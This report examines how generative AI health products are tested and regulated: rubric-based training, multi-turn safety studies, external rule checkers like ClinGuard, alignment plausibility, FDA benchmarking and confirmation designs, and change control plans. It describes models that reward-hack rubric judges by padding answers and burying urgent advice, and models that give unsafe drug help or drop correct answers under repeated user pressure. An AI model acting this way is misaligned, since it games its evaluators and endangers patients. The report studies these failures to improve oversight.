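Coverage rose by about a fifth, while appropriateness fell by half. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and one gave the instruction to call an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause of the fall in appropriateness.

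The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. Editing answers to name an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did better, raising appropriateness to 66.3, but the model's score on a medical exam fell by almost 6 points. A developer with good example answers may not need a rubric reward.

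Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this kind of training can go wrong. In one, the judging model gives credit the answer hasn't earned, for instance by accepting an answer that includes only one of two required facts. With a weak judging model, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judging model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

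In the other, the judging model applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves something out. This happened even when a model was trained with the better judging model. Strong models using the rubric chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model's on 78.4%. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, and factual correctness was 0.85 points lower. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things to include, while less than 9% went to accuracy or things to avoid.

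Physicians can reduce the problem by correcting the criteria. In *ClinAlign*, training on rubrics that doctors had corrected worked better than training on a model's draft rubrics, partly because the corrected versions had fewer vague items to exploit. But the gains in medicine were measured on HealthBench, which also scores answers with rubrics.

None of these experiments shows how independent clinicians would rate the answers after training, because models did the scoring. Models' ratings don't match clinicians' very closely. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four physicians made blinded comparisons to check a clinical model trained on rubrics, and a judging model's preferences matched theirs with a kappa of only 0.42. A hospital should ask the developer to have clinicians compare answers from before and after training, without a rubric and without knowing which is which.

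### Long conversations and pressure from the user

A model may follow a principle in its first reply and violate it in a later one. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *TAF-MED* with 500 scripted conversations that physicians had reviewed. In each one, a patient with a serious problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat themselves and asks for help with a drug. They then ask twice more in different ways, perhaps as a hypothetical question or on behalf of someone else. Across eight models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second replies. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4% later became unsafe. That share ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

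These results are better founded than most, because two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without knowing which model had written them, and the automated labels matched their agreed verdicts 94.3% of the time. But the definition of "unsafe" was strict. It included naming a suitable drug while also urging the patient to see a doctor, which some clinicians would consider reasonable for a patient who can't get care. The experiment shows that a test of first replies would miss most of the failures. It doesn't show that a principle about self-treatment would fail, because the models had no instructions on the subject. It also can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of new wording, since both changed together.

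Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested whether 17 models would give up a sound answer when a user kept suggesting others. They used multiple-choice medical questions and introduced the wrong answers one at a time instead of all at once. On difficult published cases, this lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 2.3 points. But when it should have rejected every option, the share of cases in which it did so fell by 29.5 points. After rejecting one wrong option, some models were about as likely to accept another wrong one as the right one.

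This resembles flattery, but the user made suggestions without insisting, so the models may just have been unsure. Guo and colleagues cite other research in which models went along with false medical claims in up to 100% of cases when users insisted. For the reassurance principle, the equivalent risk is that the woman keeps proposing new explanations for the fluttering until the assistant accepts one.

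In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score also fell, from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Later questions may be harder, so conversation length probably explains only part of the drop. Most of these conversations are short, while the woman may write to her assistant every evening for months.

### Rules outside the model

If training can't guarantee that a model follows a principle, a hospital can add a check that doesn't depend on training. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for AI systems that coordinate care, for example by finding a nursing facility for a patient who is leaving hospital. When the AI system proposes an action, separate software checks whether the system has permission, whether each claim points to a source in the record, whether the action follows hospital policy, whether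 anything is missing, and who is responsible. The software then approves the action, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person.

People write these rules, and nobody uses the verdicts to train the AI system, which makes it harder for the system to learn to get around the rules. The same rules can stay in place when the hospital changes models. An alarm goes off if the software starts approving everything, because the checks may have stopped working.

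To test ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues inserted errors into proposals, such as an invented policy number or a half-finished task reported as complete. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 errors in synthetic patient records and 87.4% of 500 in records from real patients. These high rates are unsurprising because they had derived the types of error from the rules. More importantly, no proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show whether ClinGuard lets good actions through. It has not yet run in live care, although a trial at Duke is planned.

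Rules of this kind suit requirements that somebody can define exactly. A hospital could block any reply to a patient who reports a sudden headache and has a blood thinner on record, unless the reply sends him to emergency care. The software would still have to recognise "it came out of nowhere" as a sudden headache, and ClinGuard returns or escalates anything it can't interpret confidently. Nobody can write a fixed rule that detects whether a reply has eased the woman's worry or made it worse.

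### Alignment plausibility

Williams and colleagues' alignment plausibility would give regulators a way to assess all this together. They start from how society keeps human therapists safe. Professional codes set out values, training instils them, and a supervisor regularly reviews the therapist's work. The corresponding levels for an AI system are:

- Value specification, in which a clinical constitution states how the system should behave.
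- Training, in which the developer chooses the text that the model learns from, has clinicians help design the reward, and measures at each stage whether the values have taken hold.
- Oversight, in which people follow conversations over weeks or months, look for harms such as growing dependency, and have a procedure for reporting and correcting them.

The term "alignment plausibility" comes from biological plausibility. A developer who wants authorisation for a health product usually has to show that it works and explain why. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, might explain how the light its sensor measures tracks blood flow. The explanation makes it less likely that good results were a coincidence. Similarly, alignment plausibility would give a regulator a reason to expect good behaviour in untested conversations. The developer would make the case for a whole product,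 with a stated use and group of patients, and would choose its own measures, perhaps above a minimum set by the regulator.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with an assurance case, a structured argument in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and those rest on evidence. Developers can use such a case to argue that a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that the system can be trusted not to cause it. A therapy chatbot can say harmful things, and filters that check single messages miss harms that build up over many sessions. The main claim for the fictional TheraGPT is therefore that it can be trusted to benefit its users and not harm them. Three claims support this, one for each level, and each divides into sub-claims that need evidence from the product itself. Williams and colleagues argue that all three are necessary and "together sufficient".

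Whether the three claims are sufficient depends on what the claim about training means. If it means that the developer used a sound procedure, all three claims could be true of a harmful product. The developers of the model that buried the call for an ambulance had used sensible criteria and a standard training method. If it means that the model keeps to its values in conversations nobody has tested, the argument is much stronger, but at present nobody can prove that claim. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there are few reliable ways to detect alignment failures before release, and that the science of measuring alignment lacks the depth of the physiology behind biological plausibility. Oversight can't fully make up for this, because it often detects a harm only after some patients have suffered it.

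An assistant could follow the reassurance principle perfectly and still not help users, because the principle rests on an assumption about worry that may be wrong. Biological plausibility has the same limit, which is why regulators don't normally accept a plausible mechanism in place of results. Alignment plausibility calls for evidence, before and after release, that the system conforms to its values, but this evidence doesn't show that patients get better.

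Williams and colleagues reply that the immature science is a reason to adopt the standard now, since it would push developers to create the missing measures. This is a reasonable argument for using the standard to reject products, but a weaker one for using it to approve them. A regulator could reject a therapy chatbot whose maker can't state the chatbot's values, show how it trained them in, or say who is watching for harm. But until the measures exist, a product that satisfies all three levels should still have to show good results in patients.

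### One adherence test from start to finish

A hospital can test whether a system follows one principle without waiting for that science. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant on the reassurance principle, and the hospital writes 200 scripted conversations to test it. The symptom stays the same in 80 of them, and a warning sign appears in the other 120.

The conversations should vary in the symptom, the patient's age and fluency, how hard the patient pushes, and whether the important message comes on the second evening or the twentieth. The developer shouldn't see them beforehand. The hospital runs each one twice, once with the trained assistant and once with the same model before training, so it can tell whether the training made a difference.

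Two clinicians score every conversation separately, in random order and without knowing which version they are reading, and a third settles disagreements. They answer concrete questions, such as whether the assistant told the patient to seek urgent care in its next reply. At three minutes a reading, the 800 readings take 40 hours. A judging model would be cheaper, but if nearly all the conversations pass, a model that approved everything would still look accurate.

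The people who drafted the principle set the pass marks before anyone sees a result. They might require the system to pass at least 72 of the 80 unchanged cases (90%), since a failure there usually leaves the patient with nothing worse than another anxious evening. For the warning signs, they might allow no failures. Even a perfect score on 120 conversations could occur with a true failure rate of 2.5%, so it would justify a larger test but not release.

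Suppose the trained assistant passes 76 of the 80 unchanged cases, compared with 22 before training. The training has clearly changed its behaviour. It also passes 117 of the 120 cases with a warning sign. Its overall score is high, at 193 out of 200 (96.5%), but all three dangerous failures come from the 24 conversations in which the patient writes in limited English. In one of them, the patient writes that on the stairs "my head go black", and the assistant treats this as another request for reassurance.

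If the failures were unrelated to language, the chance that all three would fall in this group is about 0.7% (24/120 × 23/119 × 22/118). The hospital should be a little careful with this figure, because dividing patients in enough ways will eventually produce a group that has unusually many failures by chance. It can check by rewriting the 24 conversations in fluent English and changing nothing else. If the assistant then catches every warning sign, language is very probably the cause.

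The assistant has failed the test, and the failure is serious for these patients. It missed one in eight of their warning signs, and with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Good results for other patients don't make it safer for them. The hospital could exclude these patients from the intended use, but they may have the most trouble getting help elsewhere, so it would have to offer them an alternative, such as a nurse with an interpreter. If the developer retrains the assistant, the hospital should test it on new conversations, because the developer may have fixed only the phrases that failed. The hospital should also repeat the other 176 conversations, because an assistant that had learned to treat every unclear phrase as an emergency would pass the new test but send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

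## Testing clinical competence before release

An assistant could follow the reassurance principle perfectly and still get a dose wrong. Somebody therefore has to test the whole product on the work it will do, although no test can cover everything patients might type. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers adapting medicine's approach to new doctors, who pass examinations and then work under supervision.

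### The examination

In the first stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, the developer runs the product on prepared cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that such tests could cover, and a developer would choose among them based on the product's use and risk.

Four of the elements concern clinical proficiency: knowledge, analysis, calculation and communication. For the headache chatbot, a knowledge test might check whether it can state that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain. An analysis test would check whether it asks how suddenly the pain began or diagnoses a tension headache too early. Calculation covers tasks such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function, and communication includes whether a patient who reads poorly would understand the answer.

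Three more elements concern safety. The chatbot should recognise an emergency as the conversation unfolds, stay within its intended use even when a user tries to manipulate it, and indicate when its answer is uncertain. Refusing too many questions and escalating needlessly both count as failures. Two elements test whether the chatbot still performs well when the wording changes and across patient groups. The last element applies to systems that carry out tasks, and includes whether they get a person's approval before doing something irreversible.

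The developer would set the pass marks before testing the finished product. The graders, including any AI models, would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. By that standard, OpenAI's results for its own models on its own HealthBench tests would be weak evidence.

The FDA recognises other weaknesses in public benchmarks. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the cases may not resemble the patients who will use the product. Innolitics reports that the agency is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products. A shared benchmark would be useful only if most of its questions stayed secret, because developers would otherwise train their models on them.

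### Five ways to confirm the result

Benchmarking leaves out real patients and busy clinics, so the FDA proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation. The agency describes five designs for this stage, and how much confirmation a developer must provide would depend on the product's risk.

The simplest test is a retrospective evaluation, which runs the product on information from past patients. Peter Brodeur and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o1 model and the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available at triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced physicians. Real records are messier than exam questions, and researchers can check the model's answers against the eventual diagnosis. But nurses and doctors had already chosen which questions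 to ask and written down the answers, so the study tested how well the model analyzed information but not whether it could get that information from a frightened patient.

In shadow deployment, the product runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. In a 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues tested a tool that warns clinicians about possible errors. For one group of clinicians, the tool ran without showing its warnings. Shadow deployment can show whether the necessary data arrive in time and how often the tool would interrupt people, but not how clinicians would respond.

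Shadow deployment also suits a tool that reads records much better than one that talks to patients. If the headache chatbot shadows a nurse's telephone line, it can draft a reply to each thing the caller says, but the caller answers only the nurse's questions. The longer the call goes on, the less it resembles a conversation the chatbot would have had.

Standardised patients are trained actors who play the same case for each doctor or system, and medical schools already use them in examinations. In 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors consult either the company's AMIE system or one of 20 primary care physicians by text, using 159 scenarios. Specialists who read the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The physicians weren't used to consulting by text, which probably lowered their scores. Actors also describe their symptoms more reliably than many patients do.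 Standardised patients are useful for testing dangerous cases, because nobody is harmed if the system misses a bleed, but they test only the situations that somebody thought to write.

In clinician adjudication, independent clinicians judge the product's output on real cases. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) used this method on 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The reviewers rated the AI's first recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' final decisions as optimal in 67%. K Health, which makes the product, funded the study. Reviewers who work from a record may miss something that the treating physician saw or heard, and they share their profession's beliefs. A panel of intensive-care doctors could judge whether the vasopressin rule is reasonable, but not whether it starts the drug at the right time.

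In a prospective study, researchers let the product affect care and measure the results. The Nairobi study was also prospective, because a second group of clinicians could see the warnings. Over 39,849 visits, the clinicians who saw them made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. A prospective study is the only one of the five designs that shows how people act on the advice and whether patients benefit, though a result from Nairobi may not carry over to a hospital in Ohio. The FDA has suggested that not every device would need a prospective study.

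### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's main argument that nobody tests doctors on every situation they may meet. Examiners test a sample of their knowledge and reasoning and infer the rest.

That inference works because examiners can presume a great deal about a candidate. By the final exam, she has spent years with patients, can tell when a child is seriously ill, and will usually notice when she is out of her depth, so the exam doesn't need to test these abilities. Medical schools also have long experience of how students with good and bad marks turn out as doctors, but nobody has that experience with language models.

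Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each answer 190 of 200 questions correctly. The doctor's ten mistakes all concern rare hormone disorders, and she would refer those patients to a specialist anyway. The chatbot's mistakes are scattered, and one is a misplaced decimal point in a child's dose. Despite their equal scores, the chatbot's next mistake is much harder to predict.

Some evidence suggests that models' errors follow unfamiliar patterns. Studies by Guo and colleagues and by Jamil and Schmitt found that models could respond well at first and then fail when the user suggested another answer or reworded a request. Neither study gave doctors the same test, so how much models differ from doctors is uncertain. But it would be unwise to assume that a model that answers a question correctly will still do so when a patient rewords it.

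The comparison with doctors also understates how much testing is possible. No doctor could sit an exam with 30,000 cases, but a chatbot can finish one over a weekend and then repeat every case in 20 different wordings. Medical training is a good source of ideas for tests but a poor guide to how much testing a device needs.

### Setting a pass mark without a right answer

Lenz raises a more basic objection. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from design inputs, the written requirements a product has to meet. A thermometer maker, for example, can require every reading to be within 0.1 degrees of the true temperature. The FDA acknowledges that generative products give varied answers but doesn't explain how their makers should write such requirements. Lenz thinks this question arguably should have come before any discussion of risk or testing.

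Nobody can write down the correct reply to every patient, but a maker can still specify what a reply must do or avoid in a given situation, and how often the product may fail. The difficulty is justifying that limit, which requires comparing the product with something else.

A device could be tested against current care. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency as suggesting a comparison with "a median clinician in practice". If clinicians will use the device themselves, the test could compare clinicians with and without it. Testing against current care comes close to answering a hospital's question of whether patients would do better than they do now. But half of all clinicians are better than the median one, and their patients could get worse care. The FDA also hasn't decided whether the reference should be a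 generalist or a specialist, and neither may be a realistic alternative for someone who has no doctor.

The FDA's other suggestion, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, can be a much higher standard. For example, OpenAI's product for clinicians easily outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional, but it would have failed if physicians had set the pass mark at 60. Physicians may also disagree too much to reach a consensus, and where they do reach one, any real improvement on their habits would be marked as an error.

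Patient outcomes don't have that problem, and they are what patients care about most, but they are often too rare to use. Suppose one headache in 1,000 is caused by a bleed, and half of the patients with a bleed die or are left disabled. A chatbot that reduced this share to 40% would be a major advance, but a randomised trial would need about 1.4 million people with headaches to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

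A body will probably need all three. Consensus can supply the minimum standard for every reply, and current care the benchmark for overall performance. Outcomes are necessary when a product recommends something that experts can't judge, as the vasopressin rule does.

Overall performance also depends on how much worse one kind of error is than another. Suppose the patients and clinicians on a hospital's panel would accept 50 needless emergency visits to catch one bleed. The hospital can count each missed bleed as 50 points and each needless visit as 1, and a lower total is better. The table applies this scoring to 10,000 invented conversations, 100 of which involve a bleed, and shows how the results would change if the panel had chosen 20 instead of 50.

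| | Bleeds missed | Needless visits | Total if a bleed counts as 50 | Total if a bleed counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 10 | 200 | 700 | 400 |
| Chatbot A | 2 | 400 | 500 | 440 |
| Chatbot B | 8 | 150 | 550 | 310 |

With the first weight, both chatbots do better than current care, and A does best. With the second, A does worse than current care and fails. More testing wouldn't show which result is right, because each chatbot's behavior is the same in both columns. A maker could use "a total no higher than current care" as a design input, which partly answers Lenz's objection, but only after somebody has asked patients and clinicians for the weight. The total also leaves out any harm that nobody thought to list.

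### How many cases are enough

The FDA has asked how large these studies should be. For serious errors, the arithmetic is discouraging. If a product makes a serious error in a fraction r of cases, the probability that n independent cases contain none is:

(1 − r)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of r that brings this probability down to 5%. It is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors per 100,000 uses |
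|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A system that makes no serious errors in 1,000 test cases could still make 300 in every 100,000 uses. To rule out a rate of serious errors above 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 error-free cases. The studies of clinical confirmation are far smaller. Even if AMIE had made no serious errors in its 159 scenarios, its true rate could have been almost 2%.

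A good product can also fail a test this strict. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. The developer could decide in advance to allow one error, but would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

Reading 30,000 answers at three minutes each would also take one clinician 1,500 hours, and a second clinician who checked every answer would need another 1,500. Innolitics, which helps companies with FDA submissions, would have clinicians label perhaps 1,000 answers and use those to develop an AI judge for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but the upper bound then applies only to errors that the judge can detect. If the judge misses half of all errors, the true rate could be twice the figure in the table. The developer can test the judge on answers with known serious errors, though a judge that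 catches all of 60 such errors might still miss about 5% of serious errors in general.

Concentrating the testing on dangerous cases is often better. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations involves an emergency and the only serious error is to miss one. If the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, its overall rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Showing that takes about 300 emergencies without a miss, instead of 30,000 ordinary conversations. The test emergencies have to resemble real ones, and the method can't find serious errors in conversations that looked harmless, such as a wrong dose for a child with a mild fever. A developer would still need a large random sample to look for those.

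Either way, the test cases have to be independent. A developer that rewords 300 cases 100 times each has 30,000 conversations that cover only 300 clinical situations.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

Since few developers will test 30,000 cases with clinicians, the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the AI in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from cheaper applications, but the argument has some merit, because a popular chatbot may have 30,000 conversations with real users in a week.

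The drawback is that patients are exposed to the errors while everyone is learning about them. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations on average. It has a 37% chance of making none in a 1,000-case test. If it has 5,000 conversations a day after release, it will make about five serious errors a day. Clinicians who review a random 1% of conversations will see one of these errors about every 20 days, and by then about 100 patients will have received dangerous advice.

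If the chatbot is instead released slowly, at 100 conversations a day, and clinicians read all of them the same day, they can expect to find the first serious error after about ten days, when it has affected one patient. Reaching 30,000 conversations would then take 300 days, which most companies would probably find frustrating.

The trade therefore seems reasonable when reviewers can spot an error quickly, the harm is reversible, and the maker can't expand the product's use until the evidence is available. Utah's trial of acne creams fits this description fairly well. A system that starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke does not, because a wrong decision could kill the patient before anyone reviews it. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for testing before release when the records don't reveal errors. If the chatbot tells the man with the headache to wait and he dies at home, its records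 may show only that he stopped replying.

It is also unclear whether the FDA would make this trade in practice. Its guidance already allows data collected after release to resolve some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to rely on such data. The agency may also need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the proposed tests before release fit existing processes but the monitoring might not, while according to Mondaq's analysis the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation. If the FDA did accept weaker evidence at the start, it would be safer to grant an authorisation that expires unless the promised evidence arrives. Otherwise, the agency would have to justify withdrawing a product that hospitals and patients had come to depend on.

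### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The comments came from patients, health-care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) challenges the competency approach most directly. The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers and foundation model developers, objects to the idea of general "competency" because the word suggests humanlike ability. It wants tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use. The FDA also plans to test each product for its intended use, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary. But the Chamber has a point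 if a high score for medical knowledge would otherwise count as evidence of performance on a task that nobody had tested. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would produce evidence reliable enough to support a review.

The Chamber supports rating products by what they do and by the consequences of an error, but it wants the ratings to guide how much evidence is required, not to decide the approval route automatically. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The concern is fair, and the agency could reduce that incentive by making the required number of cases rise gradually with risk.

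Provider groups were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of most testing before release, because a hospital can't run 30,000 cases on every product it buys. But the hospital knows more about its own patients and staff, so it would still need to check that the product works there.

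Earlier consultations produced similar divisions. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval routes. According to Healthcare Dive, when the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting and industry groups opposed requirements that would apply to every device. If that opposition succeeded, the agency would have little reason to accept weaker evidence before release, because it couldn't count on getting stronger evidence afterwards.

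The positions of the Chamber and the provider groups may also be harder to reconcile than they appear. The Chamber wants a product's risk rating to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. A company could then qualify for lighter testing on the assumption that a doctor will catch its product's mistakes, while doctors' organisations argue that the company should be responsible for those mistakes. A company that wants lighter testing on this basis should have to include doctors in its clinical confirmation study, give them a normal workload, and measure how many of the product's errors they catch.

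## Writing the rules for updates

Tests before release apply to one version of a product, and the maker will probably want to replace that version within months. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the regulator's choice. It can authorise only the version it reviewed, but then patients miss out on whatever the system could have learned from later cases. If it lets the system keep learning, patients may get advice from a version nobody has approved.

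### What locking costs and what it can't prevent

Some simulations suggest that locking a model can greatly limit its performance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a diagnostic model whose maker retrained it as new patient data came in. The first version detected the disease in 57% of the patients who had it. After 40 rounds, the version in use detected it in about 95% under every policy that allowed updates. But the first version had learned from only 20 patients, too few for any sensible maker to sell it. A model that has already learned from 100,000 patients has much less room to improve.

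Locking a system also leaves some serious risks in place. The patients may change, for example if the headache chatbot becomes popular with people over 80. The link between symptoms and disease may change too, as when doctors start prescribing a new blood thinner that causes fewer bleeds. Some models are also unstable, so a small difference in the input produces a very different output. Babic and colleagues therefore thought that the debate over locked and adaptive systems missed the main problem, and they recommended continuous monitoring. Even with monitoring, updates need rules because an update can change the advice for every patient overnight.

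Makers also have commercial reasons to update their products. Feng and colleagues point out that companies have changed drugs and devices to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved product, or to make comparison harder for competitors. Software makes it easy to hinder comparison, since a rival can hardly run a two-year study comparing its product with one that changes every month.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

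In the United States, a maker generally has to file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the maker has described in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without applying again. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before the law covered them.

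FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain these parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
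- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the description should specify whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether every site will get the same version. The protocol should set out how the maker will keep the test data away from the developers, how it will check that an update doesn't make anything else worse, and when it will go back to the old version. The impact assessment should cover the changes both individually and in combination.

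In the FDA's examples, the maker of a patient monitor could use a plan to retrain its software to give fewer false alarms, but not to add a claim that the software predicts something new. The maker of a tool that examines skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones if their cameras are good enough, but would need a new application to add heat imaging or offer the tool directly to patients.

A maker also generally has to apply again to change the plan itself, or to release a listed change that missed its pass mark. If the maker changes the device without following the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized. The maker doesn't have to make any of the listed changes, however.

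FDA recommends that makers tell users when a device has a plan and, after each update, what changed and how well the device now performs. But the maker can leave trade secrets out of the public summary, so a hospital that wants to see the pass marks should ask for the whole plan before it signs a contract.

### A short plan for the headache chatbot

The FDA has raised change control plans as one way to handle updates to generative products, without saying what it would accept. A plan for the headache chatbot might look like this:

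| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Retraining on conversations that clinicians have reviewed, to reduce needless emergency visits; accepting messages in Spanish |
| Method and frequency | The maker's staff make each change, at most four times a year, and every hospital gets the same version |
| Changes not covered | Advice on other symptoms or on treatment; any change in how many needless visits are worth accepting to catch one bleed |
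| Test data | 620 conversations with patients who had a bleed and 2,000 with patients who didn't, from hospitals that supplied no training data; an outside group keeps them secret |
| Pass marks | The share of bleeds caught is at most 2 percentage points below that of the first authorised version, and there are fewer needless visits |
| Release and reversal | 5% of users get the update for two weeks while clinicians read their conversations; the maker restores the old version the same day if the new one misses a bleed that the old one catches |
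| Impact assessment | Fewer patients go to hospital needlessly, but the chatbot could become too reassuring. Adding Spanish could make its English replies worse, so every update gets the full test in both languages |

The number of bleeds needed in the test depends on the 2-point limit. If the old and new versions disagree on 4% of bleeds, 620 cases give an equally good update about an 80% chance of passing. A limit of 1 point would require about 2,500 cases, and a limit of 5 points about 100. Makers therefore have a financial reason to ask for a looser limit, and a regulator should ask how the maker chose it.

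Four updates a year may be too many for staff to keep up with, because nurses who have learned when the chatbot tends to be wrong will have to learn this again after each update. A hospital could ask the maker to save small improvements for one or two releases a year and send out only urgent repairs in between.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other regulators have adopted similar ideas in different legal forms. Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a learning system doesn't count as a "substantial modification", and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. But the Act's duties for high-risk devices don't apply yet, and the EU's device regulations came into force without an equivalent exception. A maker that needs an outside assessor's approval will usually have to take significant changes back to the assessor.

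The United Kingdom's regulator, the FDA, and Health Canada jointly published guiding principles for change plans in 2023. The principles call for plans that are focused, bounded, transparent, and based on risk and evidence. They help a maker write a plan but don't by themselves exempt it from review. Japan went further by amending its device law in 2019 to let the regulator confirm a plan for future improvements. The maker can then notify the regulator of a planned change instead of applying for a new approval.

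These differences matter even to a hospital that buys in only one country. A maker might release an update in the United States under its plan while European hospitals keep the old version until an assessor has reviewed the new one. Studies from Berlin and Boston could then test different systems under the same product name. Researchers should report the version number, and hospitals should check it before relying on the results.

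### Changes that nobody listed

A change control plan can authorise only the kinds of change that the manufacturer foresaw. In slides on an earlier draft of the guidance, FDA described the list of modifications as what a manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". That intention is easy to state for a change such as supporting another camera, but much harder to state for a learned standard, because retraining can change the standard in ways the manufacturer never intended.

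Suppose the maker of the headache chatbot retrains it on 50,000 new conversations. Most of the patients who sounded frightened turned out to be healthy, so the chatbot learns to treat fear as a sign that nothing is wrong. It also gets better at recognising bleeds in calm patients, so the overall share of bleeds it catches stays the same. The plan lists retraining, and the update passes the test. But without anyone having decided on this change, a frightened woman with a bleed is now less likely to be sent to hospital.

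Makers may also leave some changes out of the plan because they don't think of them as changes to the device. HLTH (2026) points out that a generative product's performance can change when developers modify its prompts, document retrieval, safety filters or interface. An engineer who rewrites one sentence of the chatbot's instructions could make it more reassuring without retraining anything. Lenz adds that the FDA's quality rules call for verification after release when the design changes, whereas a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct modification.

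A governing body could respond by setting limits on the system's behaviour instead of its code. The plan would require every version to meet the same limits, whether the maker had retrained the model, edited a prompt or changed nothing. For example, the chatbot would have to catch bleeds as often in frightened patients as in calm ones. The body could also cap the share of patients whose advice changes in a single update, and have clinicians read the changed replies if an update exceeds it. These limits would catch more problems than a list of modifications does, but someone would still have to think of testing frightened patients as a group.

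It could also require separate approval whenever an update changes a value judgement. These changes can be hard to see, and the draft plan above would let one through. Suppose that among 10,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a bleed, an update avoids 60 needless visits but misses two more bleeds. It passes because two bleeds are only 2% of the 100 and there are fewer needless visits. But the hospital's panel had decided that catching one bleed was worth 50 needless visits, so the two missed bleeds do as much harm as 100 needless visits, and the update avoids only 60. The update is an improvement only if catching a bleed is worth fewer than 30 needless visits.

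The maker can fix this by adding the panel's weighted total to the pass marks. It would then need to go back to the panel only if it wanted a different weight, or if an update helped one group of patients but harmed another. When the hospital amends one of its written principles, the maker should test the resulting version like any other update.

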